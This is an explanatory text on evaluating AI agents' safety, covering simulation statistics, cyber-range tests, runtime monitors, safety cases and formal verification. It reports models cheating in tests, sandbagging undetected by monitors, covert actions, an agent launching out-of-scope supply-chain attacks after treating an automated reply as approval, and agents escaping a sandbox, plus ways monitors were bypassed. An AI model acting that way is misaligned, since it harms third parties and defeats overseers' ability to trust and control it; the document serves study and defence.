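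Road testing can't easily replace simulation, even though simulators need so much checking, because it would take too many miles, as Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation argued in 2016. Road crashes in the United States kill roughly one person per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. If its true rate were 20% lower than that of human drivers, it would need more than 5 billion miles to have an even chance of showing the difference.

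Driverless fleets have since covered enough miles to answer part of the question. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, it reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference. For deaths alone, Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison.

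The company calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports it must file with the US regulator and a method published in peer-reviewed journals. The figures cover surface streets, not freeways, in cities with little snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. The figures also combine many versions of the software, so they don't give the crash rate of the latest one.

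Waymo has to decide whether to release a new version of its software before that version has driven any driverless miles on public roads. It bases the decision on a safety case, a structured argument supported by test results, and later uses road data to check the process. To study deaths, it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced a human driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These figures depend on how accurately the simulator reproduces the crashes, and the fleet has not yet driven enough miles to check them by comparing death rates.

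## Agents built on language models

Waymo's software does one job, on roads the company has mapped, while an agent built on a language model can take on almost any job that someone can describe in words. The model reads a text, outputs a request to use a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, and reads the result before choosing its next step. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, carries out these requests. The agent might repair a program in one run and answer a bank's customers in the next, so an assessor can't describe its environment once and reuse the description.

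### What changes with a language model

In Racetrack, an assessor can work out what can happen next from the car's position and velocity alone. Researchers have not agreed on an equivalent set of variables for an agent that works with text and software. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats many such agents as acting in a partially observable Markov decision process. In such a process, the environment has a definite state, but the agent sees only part of it, such as the files it has opened.

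The agent also has a memory. Everything it has read and written during a run can affect its next action, and some agents keep notes from one run to the next. Querying the agent once per state, as COOL-MC does, is therefore not enough. An assessor could count the whole text so far as part of the state, but there would then be too many states to check. On a laptop, state explosion stopped COOL-MC at about three million states. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows 10^100 different texts of only 20 tokens, and a long run can use millions of tokens.

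Anyone whose text the agent reads can influence it. A web page or an email may contain instructions that the agent follows as if they came from its owner, an attack known as prompt injection. Testers cannot list every text an attacker might write, whereas they can specify the range of road conditions a racing car will meet.

A coding agent works on software, so testers can use real programs and a real compiler, which avoids the errors robot simulators make in modeling friction and contact. People are harder to reproduce. Testers often use a second language model to play the customer or the manager, and its mistakes can count against the agent. If the simulated customer gives a wrong booking number in 5% of runs, even a perfect agent may score only 95%.

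### A simulated company network, step by step

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The test measures whether an agent can break into a well-defended organisation without human help. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describe how it works:

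1. AISI built the network of a fictional research company, with separate corporate, management and research areas. Nobody planted a route through the defences, as AISI had done in earlier tests.
2. The agent starts at a computer that is connected to the network, without any login details. The internet is switched off.
3. The objective is to gain administrative control of the research area. The agent proves this by recovering one particular secret, so nobody has to interpret its own account of what it achieved.
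4. The agent receives this objective and no further guidance. AISI disabled the models' safeguards, because it wanted to measure what they could do and not what they would refuse.
5. The score is the number of completed runs in which the agent recovers the secret.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

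A score doesn't show whether the environment worked as planned. A setup error gave the Astra models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. The result therefore applies to an attacker who already has a foothold in the network, and is weaker evidence about one who starts outside. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version. Testers also have to look for runs that pass by breaking the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs in AISI's cyber tests, depending on the model.

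The simulated company was easier to attack than a real one in some ways. It had automated protection on its computers but no security staff to notice an intruder, and AISI had switched off one of the standard Windows defences for technical reasons. Its network was small and had no cloud services or real users. But Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the simulated network may be more secure than many real company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

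Some evaluators reduce this gap by using real products. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on current off-the-shelf software and hardware, again with a checkable objective and no planted weakness. GPT-6 Astra did much better than the comparison model on easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved any in the top difficulty category.

### One success in k attempts, or k in k

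The two Astra models never failed a completed run, so their scores are easy to read. Usually an agent succeeds on some attempts and fails on others, and its score depends on how the tester counts repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then over k attempts

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(success every time) = p^k

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 8 | Success in all 8 |
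|---|---|---|
| 20% | 83.2% | 0.0003% |
| 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 90% | over 99.9999% | 43.0% |
| 99% | over 99.9999% | 92.3% |

Benchmark reports often write the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts as "pass@k", and the probability that it succeeds in all k as "pass^k". The names are easy to confuse, but the values can be far apart. If an agent has a 60% chance of success on each independent attempt, its pass@8 is about 99.9% and its pass^8 is about 1.7%.

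The right measure depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A programmer with a reliable test for a correct fix can let the agent try eight times and keep the one that works. An attacker who can keep trying also needs only one success, so one-of-k is suitable for measuring dangerous capabilities. But a bank whose agent serves eight customers needs it to succeed with all eight.

Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed an earlier AISI test, a 32-step simulated intrusion, in 2 of 10 attempts. A tester can estimate its chance of at least one success in five attempts by calculating how often five of these ten attempts, picked at random, would include a success. There are 252 ways to pick five, and 56 contain only failures, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. Putting the observed rate of 20% into the formula above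 would give 67%, but that method underestimates the chance on average. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the success rate per attempt runs from about 2.5% to 56%, so the chance of at least one success in five could be anywhere from about 12% to 98%.

Even a perfect record can leave doubt about reliability. After 12 successes in 12 runs, the tester can say with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy is above about 78%. If the true rate were 78%, the model would succeed in all of its next eight runs only about 14% of the time.

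The formulas also assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks and an agent always solves six of them and never solves the other four. Its average is again 60%, but the share of tasks it solves at least once in eight attempts is also 60%, and so is the share it solves in all eight. Testers therefore need to repeat each task and calculate both measures for each task before averaging.

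Safety usually requires an agent to succeed every time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports one test that applies this standard, in which an attacking program gets n attempts to obtain harmful help and the model passes only if it withholds that help every time. For a separate test of prompt injection, OpenAI reports the average rate of resistance per attempt, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of resisting 100 in a row would rise from about 2% to 81%. Even at the higher rate, the chance of resisting 1,000 in a row would be only about 12%, and an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than these estimates suggest.

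### Why a failed test doesn't show inability

A model's score depends on elicitation, which is how hard the testers tried to get its best performance. They can reword the prompt, improve the scaffold, provide better tools, show worked examples or train the model further on similar tasks. A model that fails under one set-up might succeed under another.

Limits on time or computing power can alone decide a test's result. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest successful run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, the model would have scored 0 out of 12 instead of 12 out of 12. A 24-hour limit would have failed at least half of GPT-6 Astra's successful runs, since its median time was 42.6 hours. AISI also found that raising the cap on computing power changes both measured capability and how fast the best models seem to improve.

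GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy are therefore evidence about that model with that scaffold and budget. AISI describes even the successful results as a minimum, because better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve them. A developer who argues that a model can't do something should at least show that the model's success rate stayed low with larger budgets and across several scaffolds. The developer also needs a stronger model or a person to solve the same tasks, to show that the tasks aren't broken.

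A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It could have a reason to do so if a high score would lead its developer to restrict it or train the ability away. In 2025, AISI tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging in an auditing game. One team trained some models to hide their abilities, and another team tried to identify those models but couldn't do so reliably. Training on a correct demonstration restored the hidden performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

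Reading the model's written reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform and avoid detection by its monitors, the model could do so unnoticed. This result doesn't show that the model underperforms on its own initiative, but it weakens the argument that a monitor would have caught it if it did.

### When the model recognises a test

Unlike a network that steers a racing car, which has no concept of a simulator, a language model has been trained on text about AI testing and may notice signs of a test, such as a fictional company in its task or a user who answers too neatly. If this evaluation awareness changes what the model does, good conduct in the test is little evidence of how it will behave in use.

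In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, looked for covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in more than 180 environments. OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of cases. After it was trained to reason about written rules against deception before acting, the rate fell to 0.4%. However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test, so recognising the test could explain part of the improvement. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness in the reasoning and more common when they reduced it.

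An example shows how far such an effect could distort a safety score. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test runs as tests and misbehaves in 1% of those, but in 10% of the runs it takes to be real. The tester would measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If the model takes every run in deployment to be real, its rate there is 10%. More test runs would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to the deployment rate.

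*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which Deckenbach and colleagues trained models further on texts that describe how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that knowing about tests can raise a safety score, though the extra training might also have made the models more cautious in general. Comparing their refusals of requests that don't resemble a test would help separate the two explanations.

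Agents can also learn more from a test environment than its builders expect. In April 2026, AISI reported on an agent it had placed in an isolated environment on its research platform, with some precautions against leaks. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

Testers usually detect whether a model has recognised a test by searching its written reasoning for remarks about being graded or monitored. This gives a minimum count, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Fewer remarks about being tested in a newer model could therefore mean that the tests have become more convincing, or that the model recognises them without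 mentioning it.

The main reply is to make tests more like real use. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks. Using real tasks removes many clues that the model is being tested, but ordinary coding work rarely creates an incentive for misconduct. In the simulation, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI added in a later revision of its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

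Realism can also make a test dangerous. In 2026, some cybersecurity tests reached real organisations' systems because the isolation failed (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026).

### Unrequested attacks in a simulation

In September 2026, AISI used a simulation to measure harmful conduct directly. It gave models a security-testing task and checked whether they attacked software outside the agreed scope through supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on. The models acted only inside the simulation, which included a simulated internet.

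| Model | Runs with a completed supply-chain attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, before public release | 29.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

AISI then told the models explicitly which local systems they were allowed to attack. According to Help Net Security, GPT-6 Astra still sometimes completed an attack on a simulated outside target, so unclear instructions can't explain all of its behavior.

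The simulated user also affected the result. GPT-6 Astra often requested permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real supervisor might have refused, so the 29.2% applies to the model paired with a supervisor who never does. That may be realistic for an agent that works overnight, but not for one that a person is watching.

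AISI had also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the figure shows what the model tends to do in this scenario when nothing stops it, not how often customers would see an attack. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. A model that suspects a test might behave better because someone is watching, as in the Apollo study, or attack more freely because the targets aren't real. Based on the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI considers it "possible" that the model would attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

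GPT-6 Astra ranked as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks but as more dangerous in AISI's. Both results can be right, because OpenAI sampled everyday work, while AISI built its scenario from lessons from earlier incidents. A model can misbehave less often in ordinary work and more often in one rare kind of situation, just as longer training on Racetrack improved the average result but made results worse in one corner of the map. An owner needs both figures, and neither covers kinds of failure that nobody has seen yet. AISI calls finding those failures an urgent and open problem.

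### Model checking what an agent has been seen to do

Nobody has model-checked a large language model agent the way COOL-MC checks a taxi policy. Großmann cites results showing that no algorithm can decide, for every system capable of arbitrary computation, whether the system satisfies a given non-trivial property on all inputs. These worst-case results don't rule out checking restricted systems, so researchers have applied formal methods to something smaller than the agent.

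*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) builds a formal model from the agent's observed behaviour. A developer first lists a few states and actions by hand. For RepairAgent, an existing bug-fixing agent, the states include "understand the bug", "collect information" and "try to fix the bug". AgentGuard logs every move between states and uses the observed frequencies as the probabilities of an MDP. It regularly passes this MDP to Storm, which checks properties written in PCTL, and it can alert a person if a value crosses a threshold.

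Suppose AgentGuard has recorded 40 complete repair runs, in which the agent made 100 attempts at a fix. Thirty attempts succeeded. The agent gave up after ten others and went back to collect more information after the remaining 60. In the learned model, the probability x of eventual success satisfies x = 0.3 + 0.6x, so x is 0.75. Storm computes this value exactly for the learned model, but the model is estimated from only 40 runs. Since 30 of them succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the agent's success rate is about 59% to 87%.

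The choice of states can also mislead. Suppose that 24 of the 30 successes came on the first attempt. The other 16 runs needed further attempts, and only six of them (37.5%) succeeded. But the model has a single state for trying to fix the bug, so it still gives a 75% chance of success after a failed first attempt. A manager who relied on it would let runs continue too long after that failure. Adding a separate state for later attempts would correct this, but the developer would have to know that it was needed.

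The choice of query in Storm also matters. One of Koohestani's examples uses the maximum probability of success to predict whether the agent will fix the bug, but that is the probability under the best policy, which may not be the agent's own. In another example, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. If these choices led to a fix with probability 0.8 and 0.4 respectively, the agent would succeed with probability 0.7, but the maximum would be 0.8.

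AgentGuard proves statements about a small model of the agent's past behaviour. Koohestani acknowledges that it can't prove anything about paths the agent has never taken. He presents a working prototype and explains how to attach it to RepairAgent, but doesn't measure how well its predictions match later runs.

### Monitors that check each action

A monitor compares each action the agent proposes with written rules and blocks those that would break them, without trying to predict what the agent will do. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues built one for simulated missions such as evacuating casualties and moving supplies (*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, 2026).

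Checking actions one at a time isn't enough. In one example, an agent obtains protected medical status for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the written description of the cargo, and sends the aircraft across. Each step may be permissible alone, but together they misuse the protection given to medical flights. The monitor therefore combines rules about place, the order and timing of events, and the content of texts. It first tries each action on a copy of the simulated world and allows the real action only if it breaks no rule.

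The temporal rules refer only to events that have already happened in the run, so the monitor can always decide them immediately. Under one rule, an aircraft may launch only if someone has granted clearance within a set time before the launch. These rules can't express "the casualty must reach a hospital", which depends on the future. The monitor therefore enforces safety properties but can't guarantee that the mission succeeds.

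The main closed-loop experiment had 400 episodes. The planner was a fixed script designed to deliver a casualty record quickly, and it had no access to the rules on who could receive it.

| | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a violation | 77.0% | 0.0% (95% interval 0 to 1.0%) |
| Episodes with the record delivered | 100% | 85.0% |

The monitor stopped every violation but also prevented 15% of deliveries. In the 60 failed episodes, the planner could not reach any destination that the rules allowed, so it could have delivered the record only by breaking them.

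The evidence from an actual language model is much more limited. Kekatos and colleagues tested the small model Llama 3.2 3B, with 12 episodes per condition. When an injected instruction was used to misdirect the agent, the agent reached a forbidden state in six of 12 episodes without the monitor and in none of 12 with it. The 95% interval for the rate with the monitor extends to 24.2%. The monitor also blocked an average of 4.6 actions per episode without an attack, although the agent could often plan around a blocked action.

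The monitor doesn't depend on which language model proposes the actions, which is useful when a supplier may replace the model at any time. But its guarantee holds only if every action passes through it. Kekatos and colleagues found that three tools could place a record somewhere forbidden without triggering the relevant check, and that the agent could grant itself the permission a rule required. They fixed both faults and reran the experiments, but they don't claim to have found every such gap. The rules about texts relied on a fixed list of keywords, so an attacker could evade them by using other words.

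MonPoly, an existing verification engine, flagged the same six moments in the evacuation test runs as the researchers' own monitor and no others. This is evidence that their monitor applies the temporal rules correctly on those runs. Whether the rules capture what the law requires is a question for validation.

### A proposed certificate for business agents

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose certifying agents in banking, insurance and healthcare before deployment. They generate test scenarios from an ontology, a structured description of an industry's concepts, roles and regulations. An agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios would receive a certificate tied to that exact version.

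Their proposal includes properties in temporal logic. One says that whenever a transaction exceeds $10,000, the agent eventually files a report:

G (amount > 10,000 → F report filed)

This is a liveness property, so a test would need a filing deadline. Tuan and Sanyal also define a bounded search of an agent's runs and a version that requires a property to hold with at least a stated probability. They didn't carry out either, and both would need a formal model of what the language model might do next.

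The pilot study evaluated the test scenarios and did not certify an agent. Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 scenarios by four methods and checked how many of 125 legal requirements they covered. Scenarios from the ontology covered 48.3%, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built around invented user types. Scenarios from a language model prompted with only the agent's role and industry covered about 41%, a difference from the ontology method that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The ontology method also did not detect significantly more of the 25 faults the researchers had planted in agents.

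Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the scenarios and also served as the judge in all these comparisons. Tuan and Sanyal repeated the study with two other models as writers and again found better coverage than with invented user types, but they kept the same judge. One author designed both the ontology and the list of legal requirements and founded the company that sells the platform, a conflict of interest that the paper declares. Tuan and Sanyal's standard for a certificate requires scenarios that cover at least 95% of the applicable rules, about twice the coverage that the best method achieved.

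## Stating what the evidence shows about safety

Tuan and Sanyal propose a certificate that would show a bank that an agent had passed 95% of its test scenarios. The bank wants to know whether it can let the agent deal with customers, so somebody has to explain what the pass rate means for that decision.

In safety-critical industries, engineers write this explanation down as a safety case, as Waymo does before it releases new software. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says that a safety case has to show that the system is safe enough for a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to developers of the most capable AI models, and to decisions about training as well as release. It also points out that developers can deploy a model to different degrees, such as by publishing its weights or only letting customers send it requests.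 An argument that supports one may not support the other.

A safety case has four parts. For the racing car, they could be:

- **Claim:** this network may drive on this track without a human supervisor.
- **Argument:** the network meets its reach-avoid requirement in the model, the model matches the track closely enough, and somebody will notice if either of these stops being true.
- **Evidence:** simulated runs, a model checker's results and measurements from the real track.
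- **Assumptions:** whatever the argument takes for granted, for example that an attempt to change velocity fails no more than 20% of the time.

An argument can be flawed even when its evidence is sound. For example, evidence that an ACAS Xu network makes correct individual decisions does not establish that the aircraft will stay apart.

### Two model entries

Each piece of evidence needs an entry that someone outside the project can check. These two entries use the example of the car in the narrow passage, which had to reach its goal with probability at least 0.98.

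| | Simulation result | Model-checking result |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent meets the 0.98 requirement in the simulator. | The agent meets the 0.98 requirement in the formal model, and no policy could meet 0.99. |
| Object | One frozen network, identified by its file, running in a named version of the simulator | The Markov chain built from the same network's actions and a named model file |
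| Conditions | Every run begins at the start state. The crash probability in the passage is 0.01 per step. | The same, and the network always knows exactly which state it is in. |
| Evidence | 18,157 successes in 18,445 independent runs | A computed goal probability of 0.9844, and a maximum of 0.9899 over all policies |
| Confidence | 95% interval of 0.983 to 0.986, by a method chosen before the runs | No sampling error, and a numerical error below one in a million |
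| What would void it | Retraining, repeated random seeds, or a passage more dangerous than the simulated one | Retraining, a sensor that confuses the passage with the verge, or a crash probability in the passage above about 0.0144 |

Only the model-checking entry can include a limit on how high the crash probability in the passage may be before the verdict changes. Somebody can then compare that limit with the crash probability on the real road.

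An entry should also record how the engineers reached the reported result, for example that they tried 90 networks and reported the best one, or that they changed the requirement after a failed test.

### Which claims the evidence can support

Either simulation or formal model checking can support a capability claim with a stated success rate, such as "the agent succeeds in at least 98% of runs under these conditions". If the agent is built on a language model, the claim has to rest on sampled runs, because nobody has a formal model of the agent to check.

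It is much harder to show that a model cannot do something. If a model fails all 60 attempts at a simulated intrusion, its success rate with that scaffold and budget is probably below 5%, by the rule of three. But a rate just under 5% would still give an attacker who can try 100 times about a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that 100 tries have less than a 5% chance of producing a success, the tester would need about 5,800 failed attempts in a row. Even those attempts would not show how the model performs with a better scaffold. A model checker can prove that no policy achieves a given result, as it did for the 0.99 requirement, but only within a formal model that someone can write down.

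Simulation and formal model checking can also both give a bound on risk, but simulation needs a very large number of runs when the bound is as small as one in a million.

Claiming that a given failure can't happen in a model requires exhaustive checking. Neither simulation nor model checking supports the unqualified claim that the agent is safe, because both start from a list of failures that someone has chosen. A safety case therefore needs a separate argument that the list covers enough failures, and this argument is usually its least certain part.

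### Combining the methods

Simulation is a sensible first step because it finds faults quickly. An engineer who sees the car hit a wall in the first hundred runs can correct the network before spending days on a proof that would have failed. Directed searches come next, and exhaustive checking is then worth the effort for the parts where a rare failure would do the most harm, if those parts are small enough to check.

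A language model's network is too large to check exhaustively, but the program that controls an agent's permissions may be small enough. Foster notes that even an agent that invents its own course of action stays within limits set by its available actions, interfaces, permissions and computing power. Suppose an agent handles medical records under 12 permissions, each of which is on or off, and a record can be in any of five places. That gives 2¹² × 5, or 20,480 states, which a laptop can check in full. The checker can let the agent request anything at any time and search for a way that a record could reach a forbidden place. If there is none, that result holds for every language model behind the controls, provided that every action goes through them. Kekatos and colleagues found three tools that bypassed one of their monitor's checks, and this kind of search could find such a gap if its model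 included those tools.

Proofs depend on assumptions, so the third step is to watch the assumptions in use. Let A be the event that they hold during a run. Then

P(failure) ≤ P(failure and A) + P(not A)

If a proof rules out failure whenever the assumptions A hold, the first term is zero and the risk is at most the probability that an assumption breaks. For the small racing car with the laser scanner, the important assumption was that every ray returned. If a monitor recorded 3,000 independent drives without a lost ray, and the proof's other assumptions held, the crash probability would be below 0.1% with 95% confidence. In the real hallway, such a monitor would have detected lost rays early on.

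The same approach can repair the model-checking entry above. With 10 crashes in 1,000 observed steps, the engineers could not show that the crash probability in the passage was below 0.0144. If they observe 2,200 steps and see 22 crashes, the rate is still 0.01, but its one-sided 95% upper limit is about 0.0143. They can then conclude with 95% confidence that the requirement holds on the real road, as long as the rest of the model is right.

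A monitor that counts crashes may need many of them to detect that the car has become less safe. Suppose the crash probability doubles from 0.01 to 0.02 after the car enters service. Wald's sequential test, set to tell the two apart with a 5% chance of error, would need about 680 steps on average to detect the change, and the car would crash 13 or 14 times in those steps. If even one crash is too many, the monitor has to track problems that occur earlier and more often, such as lost rays or skids that the car recovers from.

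### OpenAI's safety cases for training

AI developers have only recently begun to write documents of this kind for training itself. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

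The guidelines followed the attack on the company Hugging Face in July, in which OpenAI's own agents broke out of a test. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises the technical part:

- **Alignment training.** Developers should review training data and penalise models that exploit their test environments. They should also track whether models recognise tests, and set thresholds at which this blocks further progress.
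- **Containment.** Developers should attack their own sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run, using versions of the model in training. They should store records of what agents did where nobody can alter them.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch misaligned actions, alert a person on call and pause the run automatically before it does harm.

According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the post, the guidelines also require a colleague to write a dissent report identifying any holes in the safety case and giving an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security hole, might invalidate the case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

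The dissent report is a good idea because people struggle to see what their own arguments leave out. The automatic pause gives the monitor's findings consequences. But the guidelines call for evidence mostly from tests, attacks and observation, which supports claims about rates and about attacks that somebody tried. The containment layer might support a stronger claim because network rules and access rights are ordinary software. An engineer could check exhaustively that a given set of rules leaves no route to the internet, though not that the underlying machines enforce those rules.

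The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extended the approach and reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. The company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. It had concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxing alone wouldn't contain a highly capable model, so it uses several layers of protection in case one fails. The layers help less if they tend to fail together. Two layers that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss 1 in 10,000 if their failures were independent, but 1 in 100 if both missed the same attacks.

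The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, called the September guidelines a good aspirational list but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced systems. He worried about relying on a list of risks, and he wanted attempted misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. That proposal fits what the passage example shows about monitoring, because blocked attempts are more common than successful ones and give an earlier warning.

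### What aviation authorities ask of learned components

OpenAI chose aviation as its comparison, but aviation's safety targets are too strict to verify by testing alone. The usual limit for a failure that would destroy an airliner is about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this through flying alone would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Regulators therefore also examine how engineers built the system. For conventional software, engineers trace the code back to written requirements. They can't do this for a neural network because no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

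The European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed a substitute, called learning assurance, in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. The applicant defines the conditions in which the network will operate and shows that the training and test data represent them. The applicant then verifies the network after training, and again in the form that will run on the aircraft. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous ones for later.

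The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap on AI safety assurance distinguishes learned systems, which engineers freeze before use, from learning systems, which keep changing in service. An assessor can collect evidence about a frozen network and rely on it until somebody replaces the network. If the network keeps learning, earlier evidence may no longer describe how it behaves. The roadmap sets a direction rather than binding rules.

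### The case for quantitative guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a more demanding standard. Its framework combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier, which produces a certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model. The most ambitious kind of certificate is a proof with an upper bound on the probability of harm. In the racing example, the MDP is the world model, the formula "¬crashed U goal" is the safety specification, and Storm is the verifier.

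A formal proof is most attractive when tests are unreliable. A model that can detect a test can behave well until the test is over, but a proof that covers all of the model's possible actions doesn't depend on how it behaves during tests. People who distrust the developer can also check the proof themselves, whereas with sampled runs they have to trust that the developer reported all of them.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea. Its original plan was to use capable AI to help build "gatekeepers", systems that would check an AI's proposed actions against a formal model of one field, such as running an electricity grid.

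### Three objections to the proposal

Andrew Dickson's 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues mainly that a proof applies to symbols in a model, and that the world is too complicated to model in enough detail to rule out the harms people fear most from AI. An engineer can model a runway, for example, but not how a whole population would respond to a new virus or a persuasive lie.

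Foster's account of language-model agents supports this objection. These agents work with tools and environments for which no complete, task-specific model exists in advance. He argues that this goes beyond ordinary unpredictability, because the agent has to interpret what it reads, and what follows may depend on that interpretation. A modeler can assign a slippery road a failure probability of 0.2 but has no comparable number for the instructions in the next email the agent reads.

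Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be accurate if it is an over-approximation, meaning that it includes everything the real system could do. This works in a narrow field such as a power grid, where engineers know the physics and can bound demand. In an open-ended field, a model that included every possibility would include disasters that no agent can prevent, so the proof would fail for every agent. The opposite danger is leaving something out, which the laser scanner example shows is easy to do even when modeling an empty hallway.

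Harm is also hard to define formally. The smart-home program that ruled out an evacuation was following a formal principle. Engineers can formally define specific harms, such as a grid frequency outside its permitted range or a record sent to the wrong person, and proving that a system avoids them is useful. But nobody has written a formula for "does no harm to people", and a long list of formulas for specific harms is not equivalent to one.

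The remaining objection is that the largest network Teuber and colleagues tested had 270 neurons, while large language models have billions of weights. The best reply is that a large model can write a small controller, or propose a plan with a proof attached, and a simple program can check the result, so nobody needs to verify the large model itself. Gross's experiments with policy networks written by language models did this on a very small scale. This approach works for tasks whose solution fits into a small controller, but it doesn't help with an assistant that has to read, judge and answer for itself.

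The objections don't defeat the proposal in fields with known physics and a short list of harms. But they make a guarantee for a general-purpose agent look far off, because the world model and the specification are both missing, and faster verification tools wouldn't supply either.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes a stronger claim than Dickson's. He argues that it is mathematically impossible to build an AI system that is both fully general and permanently certifiable as safe. He defines a general system as one that can carry out any computation and modify itself without restriction.

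He starts from Rice's theorem of 1953, and a racing agent can illustrate the proof. For any computer program, one can build an agent that stays parked while it runs the program, then drives into a wall if the program finishes. The agent crashes if and only if the program finishes. A verifier that could correctly tell whether each such agent ever crashes could therefore tell whether each program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

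The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives a correct answer for all systems, but proofs about particular systems are still possible. Existing verification tools work within this limit by leaving some cases unresolved. For example, a tool that over-approximates a system's behavior can raise false alarms. In Gumbau Mezquita's terms, such a tool is infallible but not complete. He argues that no verifier can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. Useful tools can still have two of these properties, or all three on a restricted class of systems.

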